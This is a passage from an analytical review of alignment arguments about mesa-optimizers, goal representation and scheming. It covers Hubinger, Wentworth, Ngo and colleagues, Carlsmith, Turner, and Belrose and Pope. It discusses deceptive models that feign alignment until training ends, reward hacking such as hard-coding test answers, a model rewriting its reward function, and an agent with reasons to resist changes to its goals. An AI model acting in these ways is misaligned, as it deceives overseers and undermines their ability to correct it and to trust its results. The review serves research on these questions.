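Every successful model has to understand the same world and accomplish the same tasks, so Hubinger takes the first two parts to be essentially the same in all of them. That leaves the objective, and he compares the simplest one that each kind of model could have. With invented figures, in bits:

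| Model | World model and optimization procedure | Mesa-objective | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| internally aligned | 1,000,000 | 5,000 (everything the developers want) | 1,005,000 |
| corrigibly aligned | 1,000,000 | 300 (where to look up what they want) | 1,000,300 |
| deceptive | 1,000,000 | 50 (any long-term goal, such as more gold coins) | 1,000,050 |

If the developers' aims become more complicated, the first two objectives get longer and the third stays the same length, so Hubinger concludes that deceptive models must eventually be the simplest. If each additional bit halves the chance that training produces a model, the deceptive model in the table is 2²⁵⁰ times as likely as the corrigible one.

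The deceptive model is shorter by only 250 bits out of about a million. If its planning machinery took even 0.03 percent more code, it would be longer than the corrigible model. Nobody knows the real figures, but subtracting the shared parts is safe only if their lengths in the two models differ by less than the gap that remains. Hubinger therefore needs a strong form of the separation commitment, on which one can replace the objective without adding a line of code to anything else.

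A listener suggested that a deceptive model should be more complex, because it has to represent its own goal and model its training. Hubinger replied that such a model has to compute more but not store more, since it can work out what training rewards from the knowledge of the world that every successful model has. This answer assumes a planner general enough to start from a goal like gold coins or stamps and conclude that it should do what training rewards for now. If the network's planning consisted of skills tuned to its training tasks, training would have to add that general ability, which would make the program longer.

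Hubinger accepts that deceptive models are slower to run. He doesn't expect this to prevent them, because developers want models that generalize well, and strongly favoring speed seems to make models generalize worse. In an experiment on translation, the smallest networks that could fit the training data did worst on new data.

All this assumes that training finds much the same solution whatever route it takes. Hubinger leaned slightly toward this view, but he also made a separate argument in case the route matters. He cites an experiment in which researchers gave the language model BERT the same further training several times, and the resulting models sometimes generalized in completely different ways.

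In this second argument, the model starts with crude proxies, such as a faulty detector for gold coins that it uses to plan. As training continues, it learns about the world, including how its own training works. Before long it understands what its developers want better than its proxies reflect, and training can improve its score by closing the gap:

- Training could perfect the proxies. But each improvement gains less than the last, and it would have to finish before the model learned about its training.
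- It could replace the proxies with a pointer to the model's own understanding of what the developers want. But a pointer is easy to get wrong, like that of a duckling that follows the first thing it sees and ends up following a person.
- It could keep the proxies and extend them in time, so that the model wants gold coins forever instead of gold coins in this episode. The model then has a reason to do exactly what its developers want until they can no longer change it.

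Hubinger thinks the last change is the easiest because "everything else falls into place": the reasoning that already served the short-term goal now serves the long-term one. This step again depends on the objective being a part that training can edit without changing the rest, here by lengthening only its time horizon.

The talk never defines a goal; it only calls the mesa-objective something the model is trying to optimize for. It keeps the representation, use and coherence commitments. It weakens the search commitment, because the optimization procedure can be any way of optimizing, and it makes separation much more explicit than the 2019 paper did. Hubinger says that he doesn't necessarily expect models to have these three parts, but that conclusions drawn from the picture should generalize. Later he calls the clean story almost certainly false and expects "a complex mess", but says the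 same analysis would still show how much of each kind of model one gets. That is a reasonable hope if the mess is a mixture of aligned and deceptive objectives, but if the network has no part that is its objective, the lengths in the table's third column don't exist.

### Wentworth: replacing the target

John Wentworth drew a hopeful conclusion from a similar picture in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). If a model's objective is a separate part, researchers with very good tools for inspecting networks could replace it. They would find the model's internal search process and its concept of the desired target, such as what the user intends, then rewire the search to aim at that concept. Wentworth called this "Just Retarget the Search" and claimed it would completely eliminate the inner alignment problem, though someone would still have to choose a good target.

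In this proposal, a goal is whatever a general-purpose search is currently aimed at, so it is more like an input than a permanent feature of the model. It is as if the delivery firm's route-finder had a box for the destination. Wentworth thought people clearly had such a search. His example was someone he knew who, within a couple of years, had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad in time for Christmas, and moderate online debates. He added that most people don't use this ability much of the time and, when pressed, are unsure what goal to give it.

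Rohin Shah doubted in the comments that trained systems would work this way. A system that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then its behavior depends mostly on which plans it generates. If the route-finder generated only routes past the market, for example, it would respond to a request for the quietest route with the quietest route past the market.

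Much of the discussion was about A\*, a standard search algorithm. For each partial route, A\* adds the minutes driven so far to an estimate of the minutes left, and it extends the most promising route first. Good estimates let it ignore most of the map. But estimates of the time to the station are useless if the van has to go to the hospital instead, so changing the goal isn't enough unless the estimates change too. Wentworth answered that a system could generate its estimates by relaxing the problem. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which works as an estimate for any two points.

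Shah then realized that they might be talking about two different systems. The first contains a search as a subroutine. It decides on a useful subgoal, writes it up as a problem, hands the problem to A\*, and carries out the answer. The second is itself a search. It converts each input into a state of the world, runs A\* toward a single built-in goal, and takes the first step of the best plan. That goal is its mesa-objective. Shah had been thinking of the second system all along, while Wentworth had mostly been thinking of the first. Shah didn't count the first as a mesa-optimizer because he couldn't see what its mesa-objective would be.

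Replacing the target of a search inside a system has only a temporary effect, because the part that chooses subgoals will give the search a new target the next time it uses it. Wentworth therefore proposed replacing only the target of the "outermost call". A search can call itself to solve smaller problems, and these calls should continue as before but serve the new top-level target. Shah agreed that a network could plausibly have this structure, but still expected search to play a smaller part in real systems. If the part that chooses subgoals is a set of habits, like the outer loop in Matthew Barnett's proposal for systems that fail without searching, there is no outermost search to redirect.

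If the system *is* a search, the target is easy to identify but may be hard to replace. Such a system only ever has one goal, so Shah asked why gradient descent wouldn't fill it with shortcuts that work only for that goal. Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, which combines a search with specialized ways of judging whether a move is likely to win. Someone could easily make it search for moves that keep as many pawns as possible, but its judgments about winning and its table of solved endgames would no longer help. So a system can have the explicit search and explicit objective that the 2019 definition requires and still lose most of its ability when someone changes the objective, which means the separation commitment doesn't follow from the rest of the definition.

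A third commenter replied that an AI general enough to be really dangerous would have to handle many tasks, so its methods couldn't be so specialized. The Stockfish commenter answered that people are general too, but are still much better at some things than others. This seems right, but it may not matter much for safety. A retargeted AI that pursued its new goal clumsily could still be useful, unless it had to compete with unaltered AIs.

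Of the four texts, Wentworth's has the strongest version of separation, and it also keeps search, representation and use. Coherence would come from the engineers, who would supply a single lasting target where the AI might have had none. Wentworth acknowledges that retargetable search, which he assumes, might not exist, and adds that a system without it might not be very dangerous.

### Ngo and colleagues: favored outcomes

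Hubinger and Wentworth were writing for people who already spoke of mesa-optimizers, but Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) wanted to restate the case to machine learning researchers in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. They therefore looked for a definition that ordinary neural networks could meet. On their definition, a policy plans toward internally represented goals if it regularly chooses actions by predicting whether they will bring about "some favored set of outcomes", and those outcomes are its goals.

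Ngo and colleagues' clearest example is PlaNet, an agent that learns three models of its environment. The first estimates the current state from what the agent has observed, the second predicts how an action would change that state, and the third predicts how much reward each state brings. The agent generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, adds up the expected reward, and gradually concentrates on the best ones. This is an explicit search with an explicit scoring function, so PlaNet would count as a mesa-optimizer under the 2019 definition. But Ngo and colleagues say it has goals only if its reward model has learned robust representations of outcomes in the world. If the reward model had merely memorized patterns of pixels, PlaNet would be a mesa-optimizer without a goal in their sense.

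In most other respects their definition is wider. It includes a single network that never lists its options, as long as representations of outcomes, predictions and plans somewhere in its weights and activity play the same role as PlaNet's separate models. It excludes a thermostat, which makes no predictions, and the network that turns toward red and otherwise follows the wall. A guided missile is harder to classify, because it predicts where it will meet its target but never compares possible headings.

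Prediction therefore replaces the search of the 2019 picture as the explanation of how a policy could find a new way to its goal in a new situation. The replacement is sensible, since an agent that can predict what will happen if it defects now can decide to wait. But prediction is harder to check for, because it might be spread over the whole network, whereas a researcher looking for search can look for several candidates and a comparison between them. The authors say that how far existing networks plan implicitly is an important open question. They cite signs that the components of such planning exist, such as a car-racing network that learned to predict the results of its actions although its developers rewarded only its driving. Their argument depends on the forecast that such planning will become much more common as developers build more capable systems.

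Ngo and colleagues derive coherence from the way networks generalize, whereas Hubinger and colleagues had assumed in 2019 that search would provide it. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English, also followed instructions in French, which suggests that it had learned something like obedience in general. A goal that a network represents in such general terms might also apply to much longer or more ambitious tasks than those in training. Ngo and colleagues add that the broader goal may be simpler, since "follow instructions" is shorter than "follow instructions in English".

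They don't require the goals to form a single objective, though. A policy may learn several that conflict, some of them good. In their example, a policy has learned both to be honest and to make as much money as possible. If its concept of honesty differs slightly from ours, and it is very good at thinking of ways to make money, it will probably find some that are honest by its standard but not by ours. So the argument for danger can hold even if the policy's goals are quite incoherent, as long as it is very good at planning for one of them.

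Their argument about deception makes stricter assumptions. In their diagram, a policy plans using an internal reward function R, while its developers train it on a different one, R\*. A policy that plans far ahead follows R\* until training ends and then goes back to R, like the agent in the 2019 three-by-three grid. The argument again assumes a single internal objective that stays fixed while the policy learns about its training.

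Ngo and colleagues differ from the 2019 paper on why the objective stays fixed. In the 2019 paper, the objective crystallizes because it no longer affects how the model behaves in training. They claim instead that training would reinforce the misaligned goals, because those goals are why the model decides to earn reward. This seems to require less separation, because it allows gradient descent to still affect the goal. But training reinforces whatever contributed to the behavior. If a habit of pleasing evaluators also contributed, training would strengthen it too, and a policy that started out deceptive could come to please evaluators from habit, even when it has nothing to gain.

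The paper says that its concept of a goal is more general than an explicitly learned reward model, but it doesn't point out that some of its reasoning works only for explicit reward models. For instance, it observes that giving PlaNet better predictions could make matters worse if its reward model was biased, because it would pursue the wrong outcome more competently. This is clear in PlaNet, where the predictions and rewards come from separate models, but in a network that represents both implicitly, better predictions might change which outcomes the network favors.

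### Carlsmith: clean and messy goals

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* assumes the least about an AI's internal structure. Carlsmith calls an AI goal-directed if people can best understand it as a planner with objectives and a model of the world. This definition describes how to predict the AI and leaves its mechanism open, so it drops the structure commitment. His main estimate applies only to AIs that are goal-directed in this sense. If developers use ordinary methods to train a coherently goal-directed AI that is somewhat better than a person and understands its situation, he puts the chance that it is scheming at about 25 percent.

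Carlsmith notes that talk of goals suggests a picture in which a model has a "goal slot", which holds its objective, and a "goal-achieving engine", which contains its knowledge, reasoning and skills. Training can change what is in the slot, and the engine immediately starts to work toward the new goal. He attributes this picture to other analyses of scheming and cites Hubinger's simplicity argument as an example. (Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope later used the phrase "goal slot" in their attack on counting arguments.) Carlsmith calls a model that fits the picture *cleanly* goal-directed. A *messily* goal-directed model pursues goals through a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that different situations trigger, and it is hard to tell which of these are goals and which are beliefs or skills.

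He thinks messiness is quite likely and comes in degrees. People are somewhere in the middle. They can reason their way through a task they have never seen before, but they also take a cookie because they happened to walk past the jar. AIs that do many kinds of work will need to be able to reason through new tasks. They will also be under pressure to work quickly in familiar conditions, where rules of thumb like an experienced bond trader's do better than working everything out afresh.

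Messiness weakens the last step of Hubinger's story about the path of training. Gradient descent makes tiny changes, each of which has to improve the score. Carlsmith imagines a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. Carlsmith doubts that any tiny change to the connections in the man's brain would make him care mainly about the distant future. Extending a goal's time horizon slightly may also bring no benefit, if the model still can't expect to escape modification within the longer period. But Carlsmith doesn't rule out that gradient descent could produce a long-term goal, because people have poor intuitions about what small steps can achieve in a space with so many dimensions, just as they once found it hard to believe that eyes could evolve.

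A messy schemer might also be worse at its job. Carlsmith compares two equally able applicants for a job at a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to donate his wages to animal charities. Fred enjoys the work. Bob's compassion affects how he does everything, so he will probably be distracted by horror and gentler with the animals than the job allows. Training that rewards performance would then favor Fred. The picture of a slot and an engine leaves out this difference, because Bob and Fred would have the same engine.

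Scheming may also require more goal-directedness than the training tasks do. AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, adapts to its opponents and reliably tries to win, but it is brittle in other ways. To be a schemer, it would have to play well *because* it had calculated that this would give it power later. The game requires nothing like this. Similarly, an assistant that answers short requests might get most of its reward from good local habits. In a schemer, those habits would have to depend on a calculation that they still serve its goals. Carlsmith's definition of scheming therefore requires a claim about mechanism, although his definition of goal-directedness doesn't. He acknowledges this, writing that to call a model a schemer is to go "inside the model's head".

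### Counting and simplicity when goals are messy

Carlsmith's own case for scheming relies mainly on counting, in two versions. In the *strict* version, far more schemers than non-schemers would do well in training, so gradient descent will probably select a schemer. Carlsmith is wary of this version because it treats every model as equally likely. If Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but we don't know which food he prefers, the ratio is only weak evidence of where he ate. Carlsmith also points out that training can overcome very long odds. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemers for each non-schemer, and each step of gradient descent halved the possibilities, 100 steps would make up the difference, and a large training run has far more.

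The strict version is weaker if goals are messy. With a slot and an engine, a million long-term goals give a million schemers that perform equally well, since each combines the same engine with a different goal. If only ten goals produce good behavior without scheming, schemers outnumber non-schemers by 100,000 to 1. In a messy network, we can no longer count models by counting goals, because a long-term goal produces scheming only if many other things are right, such as what the model attends to, how far ahead it habitually thinks, and whether it drops a habit that stops being useful. If there are 20 such features, and each has an even chance of being right, only about one in a million of these goals produces a working schemer, and the ratio falls to about 1 to 10. These numbers are invented, and a messy network might also have many more ways to implement each goal, which would push the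 ratio back up.

The *hazy* version of the counting argument holds up better because it doesn't require the model to have a separate slot for its goal. It says only that a model could seemingly end up scheming in many ways and still score well, so the possibility deserves real weight unless there is a strong reason to think training won't select it. Carlsmith calls this version unprincipled and informal, but it is the one he finds persuasive. It still assumes that the model has some goal and reasons about how to serve it, and that scheming would be a good way to do so. Messy goal-directedness also gives some reason to think training won't select scheming, since it suggests that schemers may score worse and be harder to reach in small steps.

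The simplicity argument is more vulnerable. Carlsmith distinguishes the length of a network's algorithm when rewritten as ordinary code, which is Hubinger's measure, from the number of weights the network uses to encode it. The second measure makes it clear why training would favor simple goals, since any weights they save can be put to use elsewhere. But on either measure, the saving may be small. Schemers and honest models both need detailed concepts of honesty, reward and human values, so a schemer saves only the difference between pointing to one of these concepts and pointing to a simpler one. Carlsmith guesses that the extra reasoning schemers have to do outweighs this saving.

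If a model is messy, giving it a simpler goal may not make the model simpler. Suppose that an assistant's concern for its users consists partly of noticing when they are confused, and that the same weights help it explain things clearly. Replacing this concern with a desire for gold coins doesn't free those weights, since the assistant still has to explain things clearly to score well. Hubinger's comparison requires an objective whose length can be measured separately from the rest of the model. Carlsmith's case doesn't depend on that comparison, because he gave simplicity little independent weight.

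Carlsmith also describes how a messy model could become a schemer. One long-term drive among many, perhaps curiosity, might lead the model to plan a little about its own training. If this planning improves its score, gradient descent will keep strengthening it. Training never has to swap one goal for another while leaving everything else the same. But this account works only if the drive arises by chance and planning about training raises the score from early on, when the model could earn the reward equally well out of habit.

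### What each dropped commitment costs

*Search* is the easiest part of the 2019 picture for arguments for scheming to drop. A model that predicts the consequences of defecting can decide to wait without comparing a list of plans, so Ngo and colleagues don't need search. But without it they lose one of the 2019 reasons for expecting objectives at all, that a search procedure with a goal can be much shorter than the behavior it produces. They rely instead on a forecast about what developers will build.

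If a network doesn't represent its objective, the objective is only a summary of the network's behavior. Researchers then have nothing to find or replace, so Wentworth's remedy is impossible. It is also unclear what it would mean for a model to have a hidden goal, since a schemer and an honest model behave the same way until the schemer defects. Carlsmith can define goal-directedness without representation, but he needs representation to say that a model is scheming before it defects.

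Every argument for scheming keeps the *use* commitment. A model that represents a desire for power but doesn't act on it may simply have learned that representation from fiction in its training data.

When *coherence* is only partial, the prediction is narrower. Suppose the policy that has learned both honesty and making money pursues different goals in different tasks. It might conceal something while trading but have no reason to do so while writing a report. Such a model could be dangerous, but the argument no longer shows that its good behavior in general is a pretense, or that it will still have the same goal when the payoff comes.

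The arguments depend more on *separation* than on the other assumptions. These writers compared schemers with honest models by varying a model's goal while holding its abilities fixed, which isn't possible without separation. Hubinger could no longer cancel the world model and the optimization procedure from both sides of his comparison. There would also be no basis for assuming that a schemer does its work as well as a model that likes the work, or that training could produce a schemer by making an existing goal longer-term. Scoring well may not protect a schemer's goal either, because training keeps adjusting the model's skills, and in a messy model some of those adjustments also change its goal.

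## 2022–2024: objections to stored goals and to the base–mesa split

Every argument for scheming assumes that a trained model has a goal, and most also assume that this goal either matches the training criterion or misses it. In 2022 Alex Turner and other critics objected to comparing a model's goal with its reward. In February 2024 Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected to the assumption that the model has a goal at all. Someone can accept Turner's objection and still believe that networks store goals.

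### Reward as a chisel

Turner, a safety researcher, argued that reward changes the network during training but is not what the trained agent optimizes for. When an action earns reward, the learning algorithm adjusts the weights to make similar actions more likely in similar situations. Turner suggested calling reward a "cognition-updater" to avoid implying that an agent must want it.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts trash in a can. The robot's network is presumably processing trash and cans as it works, so each press strengthens the routines that find trash and carry it. Later the robot learns that the button causes these updates, and it could press the button itself. Turner questions why it would, since training has strengthened its tendency to put away trash but not any tendency to seek updates. If the robot has come to care about trash, it even has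 a reason to leave the button alone, because each press would make it more likely to press again, and a robot that pressed buttons all day would put away less trash.

Some reinforcement-learning algorithms provably converge on the policy that collects the most reward, which seems to contradict Turner's argument. Turner replied that the proofs assume an agent that tries every option. If the proofs applied to people, anyone would end up crossing the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug, because the algorithm would pass the drug's value back from place to place until it reached wherever they were. Real agents never try most of their options, so training never updates them on the results.

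Turner denies only that the agent's represented goal will be reward, not that the agent has one. The robot leaves the button alone because it predicts how it would change after a press and prefers a future with less trash. This explanation relies on the representation and use commitments and on a good deal of coherence. Hubinger and colleagues had already allowed for a mismatch in 2019, but they treated a match as one possible result of training, while Turner thought it was unlikely.

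Turner limited the claim that reward is not the optimization target to algorithms that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the environment. The pseudonymous writer gwern objected that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms, and *When is reward ever the optimization target* asks for proofs or experiments that would settle how broad that range is. PlaNet, Ngo and colleagues' clearest example of an agent with goals, supports gwern's objection because its search uses a learned copy of the reward function as its criterion. Turner guessed that the important factor is how much of an agent's computation consists of search at run time.

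*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a target state, which an agent's actions aim at, from a success metric, which determines how feedback changes the agent. After training ends, an agent only pursues target states, whereas people keep learning while they pursue theirs. In these terms, Turner argues that a success metric doesn't automatically become a target state.

In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner withdrew one of his earlier arguments. He had reasoned that an agent would acquire other aims before it knew what reward was, as people come to value their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system. But a language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he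 still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. He also distinguishes reward-seeking from finding unintended solutions, which models often do, for example by writing a test's expected answers into the program being tested. In an Anthropic experiment designed to lead a model gradually toward rewriting its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

One reader of the reassessment doubted that the distinction mattered in practice, because a deployed model usually has no reward signal to tamper with. Another replied that the distinction would change the whole strategy, because if a model did optimize reward, matching its goal to the reward would no longer be the problem, and protecting the reward function would matter much more.

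### An agent that wants good grades

Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022) criticizes the plan to make an AI care about exactly the objective its developers wrote by solving outer alignment first and then inner alignment. Turner thinks neither step is necessary and each may be harder than the whole alignment problem.

Turner's example is an AI meant to make diamonds. Its developers build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, and succeed in making the AI care about the grader's output. Turner says this AI cares about high grades, not diamonds, and will make diamonds only if it can't think of a better way to get a high grade. He is 95 percent confident that any such grader has inputs that score well for reasons unrelated to what the developers wanted to measure.

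Searching through more plans makes this worse. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is useless but gets a higher grade than the best honest plan. An AI that compares 100 plans has about a 1 percent chance of finding such a plan, while an AI that compares a million will find about a hundred and choose one of them.

Turner would rather have an AI that makes decisions on the basis of diamonds. For instance, it might have a learned routine that proposes "go to the diamond" as a subgoal whenever a diamond is nearby. Such an AI represents diamonds and plans, but it may lack a single function that grades all its plans. So in this essay Turner goes further than in the argument about reward. Turner challenges the strict form of the representation commitment, which holds that an explicit objective function scores the candidates, and suggests that an agent could be useful without the coherence such a function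 provides.

Turner grants that people often pick the plan that feels best, but he says that for someone who wants a fun evening, fun is the goal and the plan's high rating is a side effect. It is hard to say what this difference would be inside a program. The route-finder's code doesn't settle whether its goal is short journeys or low totals. The difference would appear if the program could edit its own map. A version that uses its present map to predict how long the drive will take would gain nothing by falsifying the map, while a version that predicts the total it will later read off the map would gain a lot. Both have an explicit objective, but only the second aims at good grades in Turner's sense. Errors in the grader that neither version caused would still mislead both, so part of his warning applies to any strong search with an imperfect scoring function.

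Turner also objects that the plan requires the loss function to resemble the goal. He compares a loss function to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. Rohin Shah had reached a similar conclusion from the fact that only the rewards a model receives in training affect its weights. On this view, developers should choose whatever rewards will produce a good agent, even if maximizing those rewards would be a terrible goal.

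### Whether the two objectives can agree

Turner quotes an interview in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano admitted to "sort of equivocating" about objectives. He said developers start with a ranking of systems, or a reward for behavior, and hope that the system will adopt "that same thing, or some reflection of that thing". Another critic argued on a forum that a mesa-objective cannot agree with a base objective at all.

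The argument is that the two objectives take different inputs. A base objective scores a whole system, while a mesa-objective scores something the system considers, such as a move in Go. Suppose the delivery firm compares programs by their total costs over a month, while each program compares routes by how many minutes they take. Since the firm is scoring programs and the programs are scoring routes, it makes no sense to ask whether the two scores are equal. The critic concluded that the 2019 paper's references to a "gap" between the objectives, and to training closing it, were unjustified.

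In this example the repair is easy. A program's monthly cost is the sum of the costs of the routes it returns, so the firm's criterion implies a score for each route, and we can compare that score with the minutes. One commenter worked out a general version:

> O_base(m) = E[ u(x, m(x)) ]

Here m is the model, x is a task, m(x) is the model's output on that task, and u scores that output. If a base objective has this form, we can compare u with the score the model's own search gives the same output. Most training criteria have this form, because they average a loss over examples or add up rewards over steps.

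But some don't. Suppose the van carries cash and the firm wants it to be unpredictable. The firm gives a program full marks only if the van takes the bridge on about half of its trips and the market on the others. No score for a single route can express this, since whether today's route is good depends on the other trips. A program that scores one route at a time cannot have the firm's objective. (The formula in the 2019 paper avoids the problem by letting both objectives score policies, but a network that searches over single moves doesn't score policies.)

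Another commenter imagined two robots, one that wants to turn the world into paperclips and one that wants to turn it into staples. Their aims are incompatible because both robots are trying to change the same world, but by the critic's reasoning we couldn't say so, since each robot scores only its own actions. So objectives with different inputs can conflict, but comparing them requires translating them into states of the world, and nobody has a ready-made translation for a neural network. If a network's representation of "red" also responds to orange, whether its objective matches "reach something red" depends on which mazes we consider and how close a match we require.

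So the argument makes the base–mesa split less clear but does not reject the represented goal. Its author claimed that whenever a trained model optimizes, there is pressure inside it toward a goal that nobody designed.

### A process that produces objectives

Turner doubted that a trained agent would have one simple objective. He expected it to have a collection of computations that had led to reward in training, each activated by different situations, such as telling a joke when a person is near. John Wentworth replied with the 2019 argument that search is more compact than a long list of reactions. He said training would favor compactness because an algorithm that needs fewer weights leaves more weights free to vary, so more networks implement it and training is more likely to find one. He expected the search to have a few simple objectives, and guessed that tens of simple proxies generate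 all human values. Another participant agreed, but thought the prediction should hold only for networks trained on a huge variety of tasks, because a network trained only to make people smile has little use for general search.

Someone else in the discussion used the compactness argument against its own conclusion. If storing a search procedure takes less space than storing every plan, then storing a process that produces a suitable objective for each situation takes less space than storing every objective. The agent would still search, but for different things in different situations, and it would have no simple, fixed objective.

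An opponent said this was only a choice of words. If an agent tries to give checkmate in chess and score goals in football, we can say that its goal is to win and that each game determines what winning involves. The first writer called this a type error, because a process that produces objectives is not itself an objective, just as a language model is not a collection of sentences. The opponent answered that there is a continuum from wanting to win, to wanting to win at chess, to wanting to win this game, to wanting to make this move, but neither persuaded the other.

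The disagreement matters in some cases. Two programs for the van could both minimize minutes on weekdays and tolls on Sundays. The first uses a two-line table that pairs days with criteria. The second predicts which criterion will please the most customers that day and uses it. The table has no entry for public holidays, but the second program can work out a new criterion for them. If the firm planned to change how the program treats Sundays, the second program could in principle predict that customers would be less pleased, which would give it a reason to resist the change even on a Tuesday. The table provides no such reason. The second program's process can fairly be called a goal because it compares results by a standard that stays the same across situations. The first program has only the two criteria, which together don't amount to the lasting objective an agent needs if it is going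 to wait for training to end.

### Counting functions and counting goals

Belrose and Pope begin *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* with a parody of a counting argument. In the parody, networks that do well only on their training data far outnumber networks that generalize, because they can do anything on new data, while networks that generalize must get the new data right too. Training should therefore produce a network that does not generalize.

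They apply this to a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. The training set contained 992 problems, and about 10^430,096,561 functions answer all of these correctly. The share of those functions that also gets more than half of the other problems right is too small for standard software to compute. Yet real networks do learn to add. Networks that generalize badly also exist close to the good ones. Researchers rewarded image classifiers for failing on held-out examples, which produced classifiers with nearly perfect training scores but less than 53 percent accuracy on new images, where guessing would give 50 percent. Ordinary training of the same kind of network reached 98.5 percent.

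Evan Hubinger replied that the parody's count should be of programs. Many different programs compute the same function, and simple functions have the most programs. If programs are exactly 1,000 bits long and a general rule needs 100 of those bits, the other 900 can hold anything, so 2⁹⁰⁰ programs follow the rule. If a memorized table needs 600 bits, only 2⁴⁰⁰ programs contain it. Counting programs therefore favors the rule by a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰, which predicts that networks generalize. This answers the parody well, but Belrose and Pope responded that it assumes a preference for simplicity under another name, and that nobody has shown that neural networks have the same biases as these idealized programs.

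Steven Byrnes applied the same idea to goals in a comment on the essay. A program that begins "the goal is" and then reads whatever bits happen to come next in memory is very short, and its goal will be arbitrary. Training tasks can't correct that goal, because a capable schemer gives the right answers whatever its goal is. Byrnes assumed that the model was already capable of long-term deception, and he accepted that counting provides negligible evidence if scheming is ruled out for other reasons. But his program still has a place in memory for its goal and a planner that can work with anything stored there, so even the corrected counting argument depends on the separation commitment.

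Belrose and Pope think that people who worry about scheming tacitly follow a rule from the philosopher Michael Huemer, which lets us treat possibilities as equally likely only when those possibilities explain the rest. Under this rule, counting goals might be acceptable if goals explain behavior, even though counting behaviors gives absurd results. But counting goals fails too if a goal only summarizes behavior, which is why Belrose and Pope attack goal realism, the view that goals explain behavior. They conclude that the probability of future AI systems spontaneously scheming is perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

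Joe Carlsmith welcomed the criticism but denied that the essay covered the main arguments for scheming, since it discusses only counting and simplicity. One commenter, who put the probability at about 25 percent, agreed that the first very useful AIs might lack the internal goals that the usual story requires. The commenter added that people scheme, though it isn't clear that they have a goal slot either.

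### The cost of a goal slot

Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces a separate slot for the goal, partly because engineers usually get better results by training one network on the whole task than by assembling it from separately trained parts. They quote Beren Millidge, who argued that fully separating a goal from the machinery that achieves it is inefficient. A system that could pursue any goal would have to keep information that is useless for its current one, and would lose the kind of single-goal shortcuts that Shah had already raised.

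The van example shows where the extra storage and upkeep come from. The route-finder needs only one number for each of its five roads to minimize minutes. If the firm might someday also ask for the cheapest, quietest or smoothest route, the route-finder needs four numbers per road and has to keep them all up to date, even if the firm never asks.

Wentworth answered that training a system as a whole doesn't stop it from developing separate parts. Evolution selected whole organisms, for example, and they still developed hearts and livers. One of the essay's authors replied that modularity was too vague a concept to be useful. Wentworth conceded that nobody had a good definition, but said that every science had once lacked definitions for what it studied.

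He also repeated his argument from compactness, but he was "pretty skeptical" that a general-purpose search would be compact in current neural networks. He expected most of the danger to come from AIs with importantly different designs. Another reader asked how the argument supported a goal slot at all. The question is fair and close to Shah's doubt about searches used as subroutines, since a search that solves one subproblem after another need not hold a lasting goal.

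Millidge's argument is strongest for a system with one narrow task. Developers now train general-purpose models to write programs, plan trips and explain tax law, which already requires knowledge relevant to many goals. Separation therefore adds less to what such a model must learn, though it still adds something, since each task rewards its own shortcuts. The argument makes complete separation unlikely but leaves partial separation possible. It doesn't affect the representation commitment, because a route-finder that handles only minutes still contains a line of code that adds them up.

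### The hospital planner

Belrose and Pope also argue that an inner objective could be irrelevant even if a network had one. Their example is a system that plans operations for a hospital. It generates N possible plans with a language model, uses a classifier trained on past cases to estimate how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate.

This system generates candidates and scores them with an explicit function, so it satisfies the definition of an optimizer. Yet "it minimizes the risk of lawsuits" predicts its behavior badly. Suppose N is 1,000 and the plan that would really minimize lawsuits is so strange that the language model proposes it once in a billion tries. The planner can choose only from the plans it has sampled, so for a plan of probability p:

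> P(chosen) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ N × p = 1,000 × 0.000000001 = 0.000001

Even if the classifier gives this plan the best possible score, the system finds it about once in a million runs. Almost everything the system recommends will look like an ordinary hospital plan because the language model learned from ordinary text, so the language model matters at least as much as the classifier's scores. Hubinger and colleagues measured optimization in bits. Picking the best of 1,000 plans supplies about 10 bits, and finding a one-in-a-billion plan requires about 30.

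A larger N would help, and about 700 million samples would give even odds of finding the plan. But Belrose and Pope say a very large N would expose a different problem. The classifier learned which features distinguish safe plans from risky ones in the hospital's records, and the plans with the most extreme scores will exaggerate those features. The system might tell the staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. It wouldn't tell them to blackmail the hospital's managers into canceling all surgery, because a plan that mentions blackmail looks less like the safe plans in the records than a plan that mentions checking and cleaning.

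Turner had already described a search that finds flaws in its own scoring function. He considered it dangerous, while Belrose and Pope find it reassuring because the flawed plans are silly. A silly plan, such as a hospital never operating, would still harm patients. But a planner that fails this way isn't scheming, and its failure is easy to notice.

The example is persuasive partly because the objective is called "avoid lawsuits". The classifier's criterion is resemblance to plans that didn't lead to lawsuits, and a plan of endless cleaning scores very well on it. If the mesa-objective is "whatever criterion" the search uses, the system is pursuing its mesa-objective, and the mistake was in the name. Ngo and colleagues' stricter definition handles the case better, because under it a planner whose classifier had only learned patterns in the wording of plans would have no goal.

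The calculation with 1,000 plans doesn't depend on the name, though. It directly challenges the use commitment, which holds that behavior in new situations should follow the encoded objective. It also undermines coherence. The 2019 paper assumed in footnote 7 that a system with search would have enough structure to pursue something coherent, but the planner searches without pursuing anything coherent.

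### Searches that build their plans

Belrose and Pope admit in a footnote that a real inner optimizer is unlikely to draw N random plans and pick the best. They expect any realistic method to behave similarly because it would still use scores to select among internal computations, and they expect the method's own biases to separate the system's behavior from the inner objective even further. Other methods would share the problem of a flawed scoring function, but they can find rare plans that random sampling would probably miss.

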